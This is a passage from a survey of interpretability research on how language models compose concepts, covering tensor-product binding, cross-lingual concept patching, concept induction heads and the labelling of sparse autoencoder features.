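which should be the vector for "queen". But success depends heavily on the test set, as the GloVe scores in the survey by Lee and colleagues show. Guo and colleagues cite a 2017 critique by Kenneth Church, among others, according to which the successful examples are often hand-picked and don't generalise.

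The scoring has also made the method look better than it is. The original 2013 procedure doesn't allow any of the three input words to be the answer, a rule that *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) deliberately changed. Let "king" be (6, 1), "man" (2, 1), "woman" (2, 2) and "queen" (5, 4). Then king − man + woman is (6, 2), which has a cosine of 0.99 with "king" and 0.94 with "queen". The arithmetic has barely moved the vector from "king", but "queen" can be chosen once the input words are excluded. The correct answer then shows only that "queen" is closer to the result than the other remaining words are, not that the arithmetic produced "queen".

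Even perfect scores on such analogies would not solve the problem of order, because being royal and being female are two properties of one person, and their order doesn't matter.

### Binding fillers to roles

A simple remedy is to use one vector for a dog that bites and an unrelated one for a dog that gets bitten, so that the two sentences have different sums. Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected a version of this proposal by Geoffrey Hinton. If "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one who is loved" are separate basic items, they are no more closely related to each other than either is to "has a handle". A network could then have one and lack the other, which leaves systematicity unexplained. Zhang and McCoy add that having a separate item for every word in every grammatical position would require impractically many items.

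In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a method that reuses the parts. It separates the filler, such as a dog, from the role it plays, such as subject, and gives each its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is a grid of numbers, or matrix, called their tensor product and written f ⊗ r. A whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

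f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The example represents "dog" as (1, 2), "man" as (3, 1), the subject role as (1, 0) and the object role as (1, 1). It leaves out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. The method gives the following matrices.

| Binding or sum | Top row of matrix | Bottom row of matrix |
|---|---|---|
| dog ⊗ subject | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| man ⊗ object | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| "Dog bites man" | 4, 3 | 3, 1 |
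| man ⊗ subject | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| dog ⊗ object | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| "Man bites dog" | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

The two sentences now have different matrices. To find out who did the biting, we use an unbinding vector for the subject role, whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. In this example, that vector is (1, −1). Its dot products with the two rows for "dog bites man" are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which gives (1, 2), the vector for "dog". Its dot products with the rows for "man bites dog" are 3 and 1, which gives the vector for "man". The unbinding vector for the object role is (0, 1), and it recovers who was bitten in the same way.

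Fillers can be recovered exactly only if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so role vectors of two numbers allow only two roles. Adding a role for the verb would require a third number. If subject and object had the same role vector, the two sentences would have the same matrix. The matrices also grow quickly. Fillers of 128 numbers and roles of 4 give a matrix of 512 numbers, and binding a whole clause into a larger sentence the same way would multiply the size again.

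Smolensky's method answers the objection to separate items, because a dog that bites and a dog that gets bitten share a filler. Any system with these two fillers and two roles can form both matrices. It is less clear whether the method escapes the dilemma. Fillers and roles look a lot like words and grammatical positions, so a defender of symbols can say that the method merely implements symbols. But the written sentence contains the word "dog" as a piece, whereas the numbers (1, 2) appear nowhere in the matrix for "dog bites man", and the system has to compute them. The method also shows only what a network could do, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks do something similar.

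### Looking for fillers and roles in trained networks

Zhang and McCoy tested whether Smolensky's formula can reproduce the hidden states of networks that had learned by ordinary training. They approximate each hidden state by

h ≈ W × (the matrix of bindings, written out as one long list) + b

and fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the squared error is as small as possible. The network itself stays fixed. The researchers tell the fitting procedure which filler has which role in each input.

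They began with small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. The networks learned to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers perfectly, with each number drawn from a vocabulary of 20. The fillers were the numbers and the roles were their positions. On average, the formula explained 94% of the variation in the hidden states. When the researchers replaced the real state with the formula's approximation, the rest of the network produced the right output 99.97% of the time. In one network the formula explained only 83% of the variation, but the output was still always right, so the unexplained variation did not matter for the task.

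For larger models, they used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as the roles. Combining 77 occupations with five verbs gave 29,645 sentences. Three of the models are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The other three are language models, for which they took the last layer's hidden state at the full stop.

| Model | Type | Variation explained |
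|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding model | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding model | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding model | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because they weren't trained to summarise a sentence in their state at the full stop. Some of the missing quarter to third may also come from interactions between particular words, which a sum of separate bindings can't capture.

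The formula predicts that analogies will work. Consider the sequences 2 1 7 and 2 5 7, which differ only in the second position. When one subtracts one hidden state from the other, all the other bindings cancel, leaving

h(2 5 7) − h(2 1 7) = W × ((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂)

The sequences 2 5 7 and 2 1 7 differ in the same way as 3 5 0 and 3 1 0, so h(2 1 7) − h(3 1 0) + h(3 5 0) should equal h(2 5 7). In the recurrent networks, the state nearest the result was the right one 99.2% of the time, with the input sequences still among the candidates. A typical sentence analogy uses the difference between two other sentences to change the doctor in "the doctor will see the patient" into a lawyer. When Zhang and McCoy computed that difference from the fitted fillers and roles instead, the analogies worked at least as well.

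The formula also yields probes without further training. Such a probe inverts W to recover the matrix from the hidden state, applies the unbinding vector for a role, and compares the result with every filler. All three steps are linear, so the result is an ordinary linear probe. For Qwen3-8B, this probe identified the right subject in 99.7% of sentences and the right object in 98.3%, while trained probes reached 99.9% for both. The gap was larger for subjects in ModernBERT, where the constructed probe reached 89.6% and the trained one 99.3%. Where trained probes did badly, the constructed ones usually did too. For example, in one of the reversing networks, both identified the first number less than 60% of the time.

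These successes support Smolensky's method less than they seem to. The cancellation behind the analogies requires only a sum with one term for each position, so the rejected proposal, which gives each word an unrelated vector in each role, predicts it equally well. The good fit to the sentences has the same limitation. The filler vectors had at least 128 numbers for 82 words, and the role vectors had four numbers for three roles. With that many numbers, some W can turn the pairings of fillers and roles into any collection of vectors. The fit is therefore evidence that the states are close to sums with one term per role, but not that "actor" as subject and "actor" as object have anything in common.

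Zhang and McCoy also tested this by fitting the formula again without some of the pairs. For example, they left out the number 13 in third position but kept 13 in other positions and other numbers in third position. Then they tried the formula on sequences that contained at least one withheld pair. The approximated states led to the right output 94% of the time on average, with a range from 82% to 100% across the networks. If the vectors for different pairs were unrelated, the missing number could only have been guessed. For the three embedding models, they also withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, and the variation explained fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. This result is harder to judge, because a formula with no information about the missing subject would still get the verb and object right, and the paper gives no figure for that comparison.

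The recurrent networks therefore seem to reuse the same parts in different positions. But the pairs were withheld only from the formula, and the networks were trained on all of them. Testing systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense would require withholding the pairs from the network's training and checking whether it could still handle them.

To test whether the language models use this structure, Zhang and McCoy used activation patching. They gave the models the prompt "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should be completed with "linguist", and a second prompt with an actor in place of the linguist. They computed the change to the hidden states from the difference between the two fillers in the subject role, rather than copying hidden states from one run to the other. Across all layers and positions, the effects of these computed edits correlated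 with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher in all three language models. So the later layers respond to the computed difference much as they do to the real one.

We can't tell from these results what the roles are, because Zhang and McCoy specified them by hand. In "the actor will see the chef", the actor is the grammatical subject, the first noun and the one who does the seeing, so using "first noun" as the role would have produced identical numbers. Passive sentences would separate the first noun from the one who does the seeing, since in "the chef will be seen by the actor" the first noun is the one who gets seen. Methods that other researchers have developed for learning roles from data would also help. Ordinary text also has sentences within sentences, which Zhang and McCoy leave to future work.

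### Changing combinations inside a model

Images raise the same problem. If a model represented a scene as the sum of its colours and shapes, a red square beside a green circle would have the same representation as a green square beside a red circle. Psychologists call this the binding problem. People whose attention is overloaded sometimes make the corresponding mistake and see one object's colour on another.

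Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, studied how three models that take both images and text represent such combinations. From six colours and six shapes they made 36 objects and computed a vector for each, using the average hidden state for images of that object minus the average for all images. To replace a red square (vector a, of length one) by a blue triangle (vector b, also of length one), they changed every hidden state of the image to

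h′ = h − (h · a)a + (h · a)b

This removes the state's component along the red-square direction and adds the same amount along the blue-triangle direction. The edit counted as a success only if the model's output included a blue triangle, no longer included a red square and still described a third object correctly.

| Source of the vectors | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
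| Trained probes | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained probes, restricted to ten dimensions | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Averages | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The middle row tests addition within a single object. If each of the 36 vectors is a colour part plus a shape part, their differences fit in ten dimensions, five for colour and five for shape. When Savietto and colleagues kept only the ten directions along which the probes' vectors varied most, edits that had almost never worked began to work. Objects that shared a colour or a shape also had more similar vectors than objects that shared neither, and it hardly mattered which colour or shape they shared. Averaged colour vectors computed from drawings of simple shapes also changed the reported colour of objects in real photographs in 85% to 96% of attempts.

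Colour and shape recombine well within one object. But if the vector for a red square is just red + square, adding the vectors for two objects doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape. These models divide an image into patches with one vector each, and they may link a colour to a shape by representing both in the same patches. This link seems fragile. Savietto and colleagues showed the models 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked, for example, whether there was a purple heart. Accuracy fell as the cosine similarity between the target and the most similar other object rose. The correlation was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. Similar objects such as a purple star and a blue heart made the models more likely to report a purple heart that wasn't there. These correlations use averages over groups of images, which makes them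 look stronger than they are for single images. A crowded image is also more likely to contain a similar object, so crowding itself may account for part of the effect.

Another approach treats concepts as something closer to sets. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, represent a concept by a matrix C called a conceptor. It lets through the directions in which hidden states from texts about the concept are strong, and weakens the others. Conceptors come with their own logic:

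NOT C = I − C

C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Along a single direction, each conceptor is a number between 0 and 1. If both concepts let through 0.9 of a direction, their AND lets through 1 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 − 1), or about 0.82. If one lets through 0.9 and the other 0.1, AND lets through about 0.10. AND therefore keeps what both concepts share.

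They tested this on Google's Gemma 2 2B with 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair of concepts. Each question had one answer that fitted both concepts, two that fitted one concept each and one that was neutral. For abortion and LGBTQ rights, AND raised the probability of the answer that fitted both from 0.29 to 0.34. Steering towards abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights raised the probability of the abortion answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ answer from 0.31 to 0.22. For political leaning and sentiment, which share much less of the space, AND raised the probability of the answer that fitted both from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model didn't choose that answer more often.

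The shifts go in the right direction, but they are small, even with the best settings the researchers found for each method. The conceptor for abortion alone raised the abortion answer to 0.25. AND NOT added only 0.02 to that, although it suppressed the other topic better. Like addition, AND ignores order (C₁ AND C₂ equals C₂ AND C₁), so it can describe texts that concern both dogs and men, but not which of them bites.

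Steering can also combine two properties of a whole answer. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried to make four chat models answer English questions briefly and in another language. For each property, they computed a difference-of-means vector and added it at the layer where it worked well alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14. Their score combined how often answers were in the right language, how much shorter they were than usual, and how relevant and coherent they were.

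Each vector worked by itself, but the combination usually had a lower average score than asking for a brief answer in the chosen language. Results also varied a lot between languages. In one example that Kang and colleagues present as a success, the 8B model was asked how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is. It replied in ungrammatical German that vaccines protect against infection and that no infection means no illness and no pain, but it didn't mention herd immunity.

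Kang and colleagues suggest that two vectors combine more reliably the closer they are to right angles. Their language and conciseness vectors were nearly at right angles in most layers but overlapped slightly in late ones. The angle is a weak explanation, because almost any two vectors in such a large space are nearly at right angles. They also added both vectors in the first half of each model, before the overlap appears, although what a vector adds stays in the residual stream. Being brief and being in German are not fillers of different roles, so success would have shown only that an answer can have both properties, not that the model can bind concepts together.

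### Embeddings joined in explicit graphs

Structure can also be built outside a vector. In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) proposes that AI systems store what they know as graphs, which are networks of points joined by links, with an embedding at each point. He calls these quasilinguistic neural representations. In such a graph, "dog bites man" could have one point for the biting, with a link marked "subject" to an embedding of the dog and a link marked "object" to an embedding of the man. For "man bites dog", the two links would swap targets. The links record who did the biting, so finding this out would not require an unbinding vector.

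The graph would keep the advantages of vectors. The dog's embedding could describe a particular elderly terrier more precisely than any short phrase. A search for cases of animals attacking people could compare embeddings role by role to find "dog bites man" without returning "man bites dog". Drexler's longer report, *QNRs* (2021), describes large stores of such graphs that systems could correct, extend and search by similarity.

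Drexler argues that this medium can express everything ordinary language can, and more. An embedding can stand for any word and for things no word describes, such as the exact look of a face. A directed graph can represent any sentence's grammar and also arrangements that grammar doesn't allow. The argument is sound, but it covers only what the format could represent, not what a system would learn to represent or could reason with. Drexler says that the claim of a large practical advantage needs a much longer discussion.

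Drexler's proposal amounts to accepting one side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. It keeps the classical arrangement of parts in explicit positions and replaces only the symbols at those positions with vectors. Because it is a design for future systems, it isn't evidence about whether current language models compose concepts, though Drexler notes that there is no sharp line between his graphs and representations already in use. Explicit links also wouldn't make the embeddings themselves readable. If training is free to shape them, a single node in the graph may come to represent a whole scene of dogs and men, and researchers would again have to work out who bit whom from a list of numbers.

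## Concepts apart from the words that express them

Zhang and McCoy's fillers were English words, so their results don't show whether a model that reuses "actor" in two positions is reusing a concept or only a word. Translation can distinguish these possibilities. A dog is "chien" in French and "Hund" in German. If a model has a concept of a dog apart from these words, a hidden state from a German text should be able to make the model write "chien" in a French text.

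### Moving a concept from one translation to another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt gave five single-word translations as examples and ended with a word to translate. One prompt was for translating "book" from German into Italian, and another was for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the book prompt and inserted it at the same layer and position in the lemon prompt. The model could then produce either concept in either output language. They scored each outcome by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the words a multilingual dictionary lists for that concept in that language.

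Over 200 pairs of prompts, the usual result depended on the layer.

| Layer of the patch | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

Up to layer 11, the inserted state made little difference, because later layers could still get the necessary information from the rest of the lemon prompt. Between layers 12 and 16, the state carried the instruction to answer in Italian but not the concept of a book. Inserting it there changed the language of the answer but not the concept, because the model still took "lemon" from the French word earlier in the prompt. From layer 17, the state carried both the instruction and the concept of a book.

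Dumas and colleagues patched a different position, the last token of the word to be translated, to change the concept but not the language. Information moves from that token to the end of the prompt over several layers, so they replaced the state at one layer and every later layer. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model wrote "book" in Chinese.

### Why averaging over languages is a test

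Two explanations fit these results. The hidden state at the German word for "book" may be the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language:

h(book, German) = c(book) + l(German)

Or the model may have a separate German concept of a book, and a routine for turning German concepts into Chinese words. Averaging the states for "book" over several languages distinguishes the two. If the first explanation is right, the average is

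c(book) + (average of the language parts)

and the concept part is intact. If the second is right, the average is a blend of several language-specific concepts that suits none of the translation routines, and the model should translate it badly.

Dumas and colleagues averaged the model's internal states over five prompts, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and five different output languages. When they inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt, the probability of the right Chinese word went up. It did not go up when they averaged over different example words and kept the two languages fixed. Five other models showed the same improvement, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically for many languages. When the researchers inserted the averaged states into a prompt that asked for definitions, Llama 2 defined the concept about as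 well as when it was given the word.

The test has two weaknesses. First, one of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, so the average included a state from the Chinese word itself. Second, averaging does damage only if the versions of a concept in different languages are far apart; if the German and Spanish versions of "book" differ slightly, their average is close to both. The result is evidence against each language having fully separate concepts, but Dumas and colleagues accept that concept and language may be entangled in subtler ways.

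*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) removed the first weakness by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. For French to English, for example, the researchers averaged over 42 other language pairs. They used 256 pairs of nouns and 26 versions of EuroLLM 1.7B saved during its training. For most target languages, the model translated the averaged concept at least as accurately as it translated the word normally, even early in training.

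They also tested whether the shared concept might just be the English word, by inserting states from prompts in which the model only had to copy English words instead. When the answer had to be in Russian or Chinese, the English states did no better than the multilingual average and sometimes did worse. English still has some advantage, since patching helped most when the output language was English and least when it was Russian, which has a smaller share of the training text.

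A higher score didn't always mean better translation. The French word "avocat" means both lawyer and avocado. EuroLLM normally translated it as "avocado", but with the averaged state it wrote "attorney", the expected answer. Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging across languages leaves only the sense their words share. Some of the gain Dumas and colleagues found may have the same cause. This makes the result less impressive as translation, but it fits the idea of a concept quite well, because a state that represents lawyers and not avocados has lost the French word's ambiguity.

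### Two routes for copying text

In these experiments, attention carries the concept from the word to the end of the prompt. The attention part of a layer has several heads, each of which moves information with its own weights. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described heads that copy text one token at a time. When a token recurs, such a head raises the probability of the token that followed it earlier. A model can't turn "pommes de terre" into "potatoes" this way, because the tokens don't correspond.

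*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) calls these token induction heads and identifies a second kind, concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. The researchers found them using words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which Llama 2 splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt had some random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again. At the end of the prompt, where "waxwing" would come next, a head that copies single tokens promotes "w". The researchers looked for heads whose output there also raised the probability of "ax", the token after that. They measured this by copying each head's output into a prompt whose first half they had replaced with other tokens. The heads that scored highest tended to attend to the last token of a word, where models often gather the whole word's meaning, while token induction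 heads attended to the next token to be copied.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group by replacing its outputs with averages. Without the concept heads, Llama 2 7B got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Disabling the token heads had the opposite effect, leaving it able to translate but not to copy nonsense. It could copy lists of English words with either group disabled, since the other was enough. When the researchers disabled 32 token heads and had the model repeat a sentence, it paraphrased, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". They compare this to a patient with a brain injury who read the word "canary" aloud as "parrot". The separation was weaker for single-token words, and removing token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia 6.9B, one of the four models.

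The concept heads also work across languages. The researchers copied the outputs of the top 80 from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian into a prompt that translates another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to write "child" in Chinese. A different set, called function vector heads, carries information about the task. Copying their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made the model translate the German word into English instead of Russian. The two sets overlap, since in each of the two Llama models one head ranked first in both sets.

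### A subspace for meaning

The concept heads also show which part of a hidden state carries meaning. Each head multiplies the state by a matrix V, which reduces it to a shorter list of numbers, and then by a matrix O, which turns that list into something the head can add to the residual stream. The product OV therefore determines what the head extracts. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added these products for the top 80 concept heads in Llama 2 7B:

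L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

Multiplying a hidden state by L, called a concept lens, keeps what the concept heads read and weakens the rest. A token lens is built from the token heads in the same way.

They tested the lenses on word analogies. A small example shows why a lens could help. Suppose that the first two numbers of a state carry meaning and the third carries spelling, with Athens at (1, 3, 0), Greece at (1, 1, 4), China at (4, 1, 1) and Beijing at (4, 3, 5). Then

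Athens − Greece + China = (4, 3, −3)

Athens is the nearest of the four, at a distance of 4.2, while Beijing is 8 away. If a lens removes the third number, the result is (4, 3), which matches Beijing exactly.

In Llama 2 7B, the nearest word was correct 47% of the time with raw hidden states and 80% with the concept lens. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers after five examples. The token lens worked better where the spelling changes, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Both lenses worked for plural nouns, as one would expect, because a plural differs from its singular in both meaning and spelling.

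The concept lens is a sum of 80 matrices, so it can pass on all 4,096 dimensions of the space. But when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest, accuracy did not fall, so a small part of the space is enough for these tasks. For comparatives such as "bigger", neither lens did better than one built from all the heads. The candidate answers also came only from the words in each task, which makes the right one easier to find than it would be in a full vocabulary.

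### Concepts inferred from a definition

A definition can evoke a concept without using its word. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of 1,854 everyday objects, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and checked whether it produced the right word. It was right 79.5% of the time after one example of a description paired with its word, and 89.5% after 24. The model did more than copy its examples. When the only example paired the tested description with a wrong label, the model repeated that label, but it shifted to the right word as correct examples for other objects were added.

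To see whether the context affected the representations, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the arrow for every object. They computed how similar each pair of objects was in each of two contexts, then correlated the two lists. The similarities after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with those after 120 examples, and the similarities after 24 examples had a correlation of 0.97 with them. So the objects keep nearly the same relations to one another whichever examples come first, provided there are enough examples.

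Xu and colleagues then compared these states with human judgements and with two older kinds of vectors: FastText, which has one fixed vector per word, and sense vectors, one for each meaning of a word.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's similarity ratings | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Predicting which of three objects people pick as the odd one out | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
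| Assigning objects to categories such as food | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

Guessing would get a third of the odd-one-out choices right, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 67.7%. The model did worst where people seemed to judge by colour or texture. It did better at rating particular properties, such as the speed or size of animals. Across 52 pairings of a category with a property, the median correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.82.

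The comparison with brain activity used scans of three people looking at photographs of 720 of the objects. The researchers fitted a linear formula to predict the activity at each point in the brain from the model's hidden state, then tested it on objects they had left out. It predicted activity in many areas, especially those that respond to categories such as faces and places. Vectors derived from millions of human odd-one-out choices explained much of the same activity, and explained more than the hidden states did in the areas that handle the early stages of vision. Like a successful probe, this result is evidence that the model and the brain share information, but not that they use it in the same way.

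It is less certain that these states represent concepts apart from words. Xu and colleagues took them from the second-to-last layer at the arrow, where the model is about to write "moon", so the state may represent the English word as much as the concept. The match with human similarity judgements shows that the state contains meaning, but a good vector for the word "moon" would contain meaning too. Xu and colleagues used only English descriptions and leave other languages to future work. They also caution that models may not use these representations when generating ordinary text.

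### Evidence for language-specific features

Other researchers have found signs of the input language at every depth. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) averaged the hidden states of each sentence in Llama 3.2 1B and trained a probe to distinguish about 200 languages. The probe's score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications of each language and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.88 and 0.91 in all 16 layers. In the three layers they report in detail, at least 98% of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to the averages for the other two, even though the same sentences had been translated into all three languages.

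This contradicts the common description of middle layers as language-neutral, but not the claim that concepts are separable from language. Suppose the states for a dog are (3, 1) in English and (3, −1) in French, and those for a cat are (1, 1) and (1, −1). A probe can identify the language perfectly from the second number, while the first number is the same for "dog" and "chien". If states are sums of the kind Dumas and colleagues propose, then the language should be recoverable. Martins and Dunn likewise say that their results don't rule out language-independent concepts.

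*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports 540 sparse autoencoder features that are each active mainly in one of 15 languages, out of about two million in the same Llama model. They are mostly in the middle and late layers. The model uses these features, since suppressing those for one language made it worse at predicting text in that language and had much less effect on the others. But a feature was selected only if it was active in at least 98% of the texts in its language, so the method finds features for French in general and would miss one for dogs in French text. A few of the selected features do seem to mix language with content. Two of the Korean ones respond most strongly to passages about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet.

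Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to separate language from content. They chose passages that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last hidden state of the prompt from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they instead copied a state from a good run on an unrelated passage. If the control works equally well, the copied state must have supplied something general, such as the language, rather than the passage's content.

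For passages that the model translated well into English, patches from the right passage and control patches switched the output to English equally well at layers 15 and 16. The right passage began to make a difference at layer 17. In a reading test with four possible answers, patching from the right passage likewise raised accuracy from 22% to 71% between layers 16 and 17, while the control stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. The choice of a particular language other than English came only around layer 24. Two other models went through the same stages in the same order. The early language signal that Dumas and colleagues found may thus have been only part of the process, with English as a default that later layers can replace.

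Qian and Scherrer also found that sparse autoencoders capture these stages poorly. The switch to English behaved like a single direction, but no set of autoencoder features reproduced it. In later layers, features distinguished related languages, but changing them at the last token didn't change the output language. The layers where Andrylie and colleagues found the most language-specific features may therefore not be the ones that determine the output language.

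### What "language-independent" can mean

Two languages can share a concept by using the same vector, or only by arranging their concepts in the same way. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) found the second, looser kind of sharing between models that had each learned a single language from separate texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the arrangements of translated sentences in two such models averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the researchers mismatched the sentences. It was higher for English and German (0.82) than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64). A single rotation, fitted on translated sentences, converted one model's states into states that another could use. When the researchers rotated a state from the English model and inserted it into the German one in a test about capital cities, the German model's prediction usually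 changed to the English model's answer. There is no reason to expect the two models' vectors to match without the rotation, so the models share the relations among concepts rather than the vectors themselves.

The patching experiments show that, within a single multilingual model, a state drawn from several languages can make the model produce the right word in another, for common nouns in languages it has learned well. They don't show that the state is independent of language, or that every model shares concepts across languages to the same degree. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports that sharing between English and Mandarin depends heavily on how a model was trained. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes the representations of different languages as neither fully independent nor fully entangled. For example, directions involving German overlap with those for capital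 letters, much as Park and colleagues found.

Representations shared across languages may not be shared across every way of expressing an idea. *Beyond Language* (2026) replaced the last hidden state of a text in mathematical notation with one from English prose, and 65% to 73% of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. When the text was computer code instead, only 16% to 22% did. The comparison is rough, because the expected next token depends on the format as well as the concept.

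Nearly all of this evidence concerns words that have close equivalents in other languages. Dumas and colleagues mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature, as a case they didn't study. Their averaging test would be hard to apply to it because most other languages have no single word from which to take a hidden state.

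## Giving an internal representation a name

In the translation experiments, researchers knew what to call a hidden state because they had chosen the word, such as "book" or "lemon", in advance. Features from a sparse autoencoder have no such label, and neither do vectors that researchers find while investigating puzzling behaviour. To name them, researchers can examine the texts that activate them, train a second model to describe them, or ask the model itself.

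### Labels for features

A sparse autoencoder often has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to inspect, so language models do most of the labelling. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. One model, the explainer, reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label. If the feature is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label might be "mathematics". If it is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the label should mention misspelling. A second model, the scorer, then uses the label to predict which of some new passages activate the feature. The label's score depends on how often these predictions are right.

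A label can get a high score even if it is too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on terriers, and the test uses ten passages about terriers and ten random passages on topics such as tax and football. A scorer given either "dogs" or "terriers" as the label would get all twenty right. A passage about poodles would distinguish the labels, but a random sample is unlikely to include one.

Even an accurate label may fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that other researchers had labelled by hand in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. They had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features. The labellers had noted that some of these were active in algebra, some in scientific writing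 and some in several languages, but the shared label left out these differences.

McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking one feature out of N takes log₂ N bits, and if n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. The average shortfall is

remaining uncertainty = sum over all labels of (n / N) × log₂ n

Suppose four of eight features are labelled "plural nouns" and the other four each have a label of their own. Identifying one feature takes 3 bits, and after reading its label, 4/8 × 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty remains on average. For the 722 features, identifying one takes 9.5 bits, and 2.85 remain after reading the label, which is as much uncertainty as in a choice between about seven equally likely features.

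McCann also proves that two features with the same label and the same pattern of activity must get the same score. The proof is correct but covers only features that can't be distinguished by describing the texts that activate them. In practice, the problem is features that overlap but don't match exactly, such as one for terriers and one for all dogs.

The 82.1% figure may not hold for a whole dictionary, because most of the common labels in this collection concern grammatical number or gender. Over half of the reused labels also appear in more than one layer, where several features may represent the same concept at different stages. McCann accepts that some of this sharing may be harmless. McCann expects labels written by models to be shared at least as often, but has not measured this.

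One proposed correction divides a label's score by the number of features that share it. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to about 0.009. This takes no extra computation, but it treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as unrelated labels, so a labeller could escape the penalty by varying the wording. The other correction compares each feature with the features whose activity is most similar. Researchers take pairs of texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only its neighbour, and a scorer must use the label to tell which text is which. If "dogs" fits both texts equally well, the scorer is right about half the time, however well the label did on random passages. McCann estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as ordinary scoring and hasn't yet tried it.

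Both corrections still rely on one model to grade another's work, and neither can be checked against a list of right answers. Kim and colleagues use three explainers and three scoring methods, treat agreement between them as a sign of reliability, and have people judge selected cases. They acknowledge that explainers may agree because they share a bias. Their system also separates bad labels from bad features. A label may miss a pattern in spelling or context, and a new label can fix that. But no label will be right if a feature is active on texts with nothing in common, or if two features divide one concept arbitrarily.

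All these scores concern when a feature is active. McCann cites work from 2023 that found that high-scoring descriptions do not necessarily predict what happens when researchers change the activity they describe. A label can therefore correctly describe the texts that activate a feature and still be wrong about what the feature does in the model.

### Training a model to answer questions about vectors

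An activation verbaliser takes the vector itself as input, so it can describe a single hidden state without a collection of texts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers that answer questions. They start from a copy of the model under study and give it a prompt with a question mark as a placeholder for each vector, followed by a question such as whether the sentiment is positive. Early in the network, they add the vector v to the placeholder's hidden state h, after rescaling it to the same length as h:

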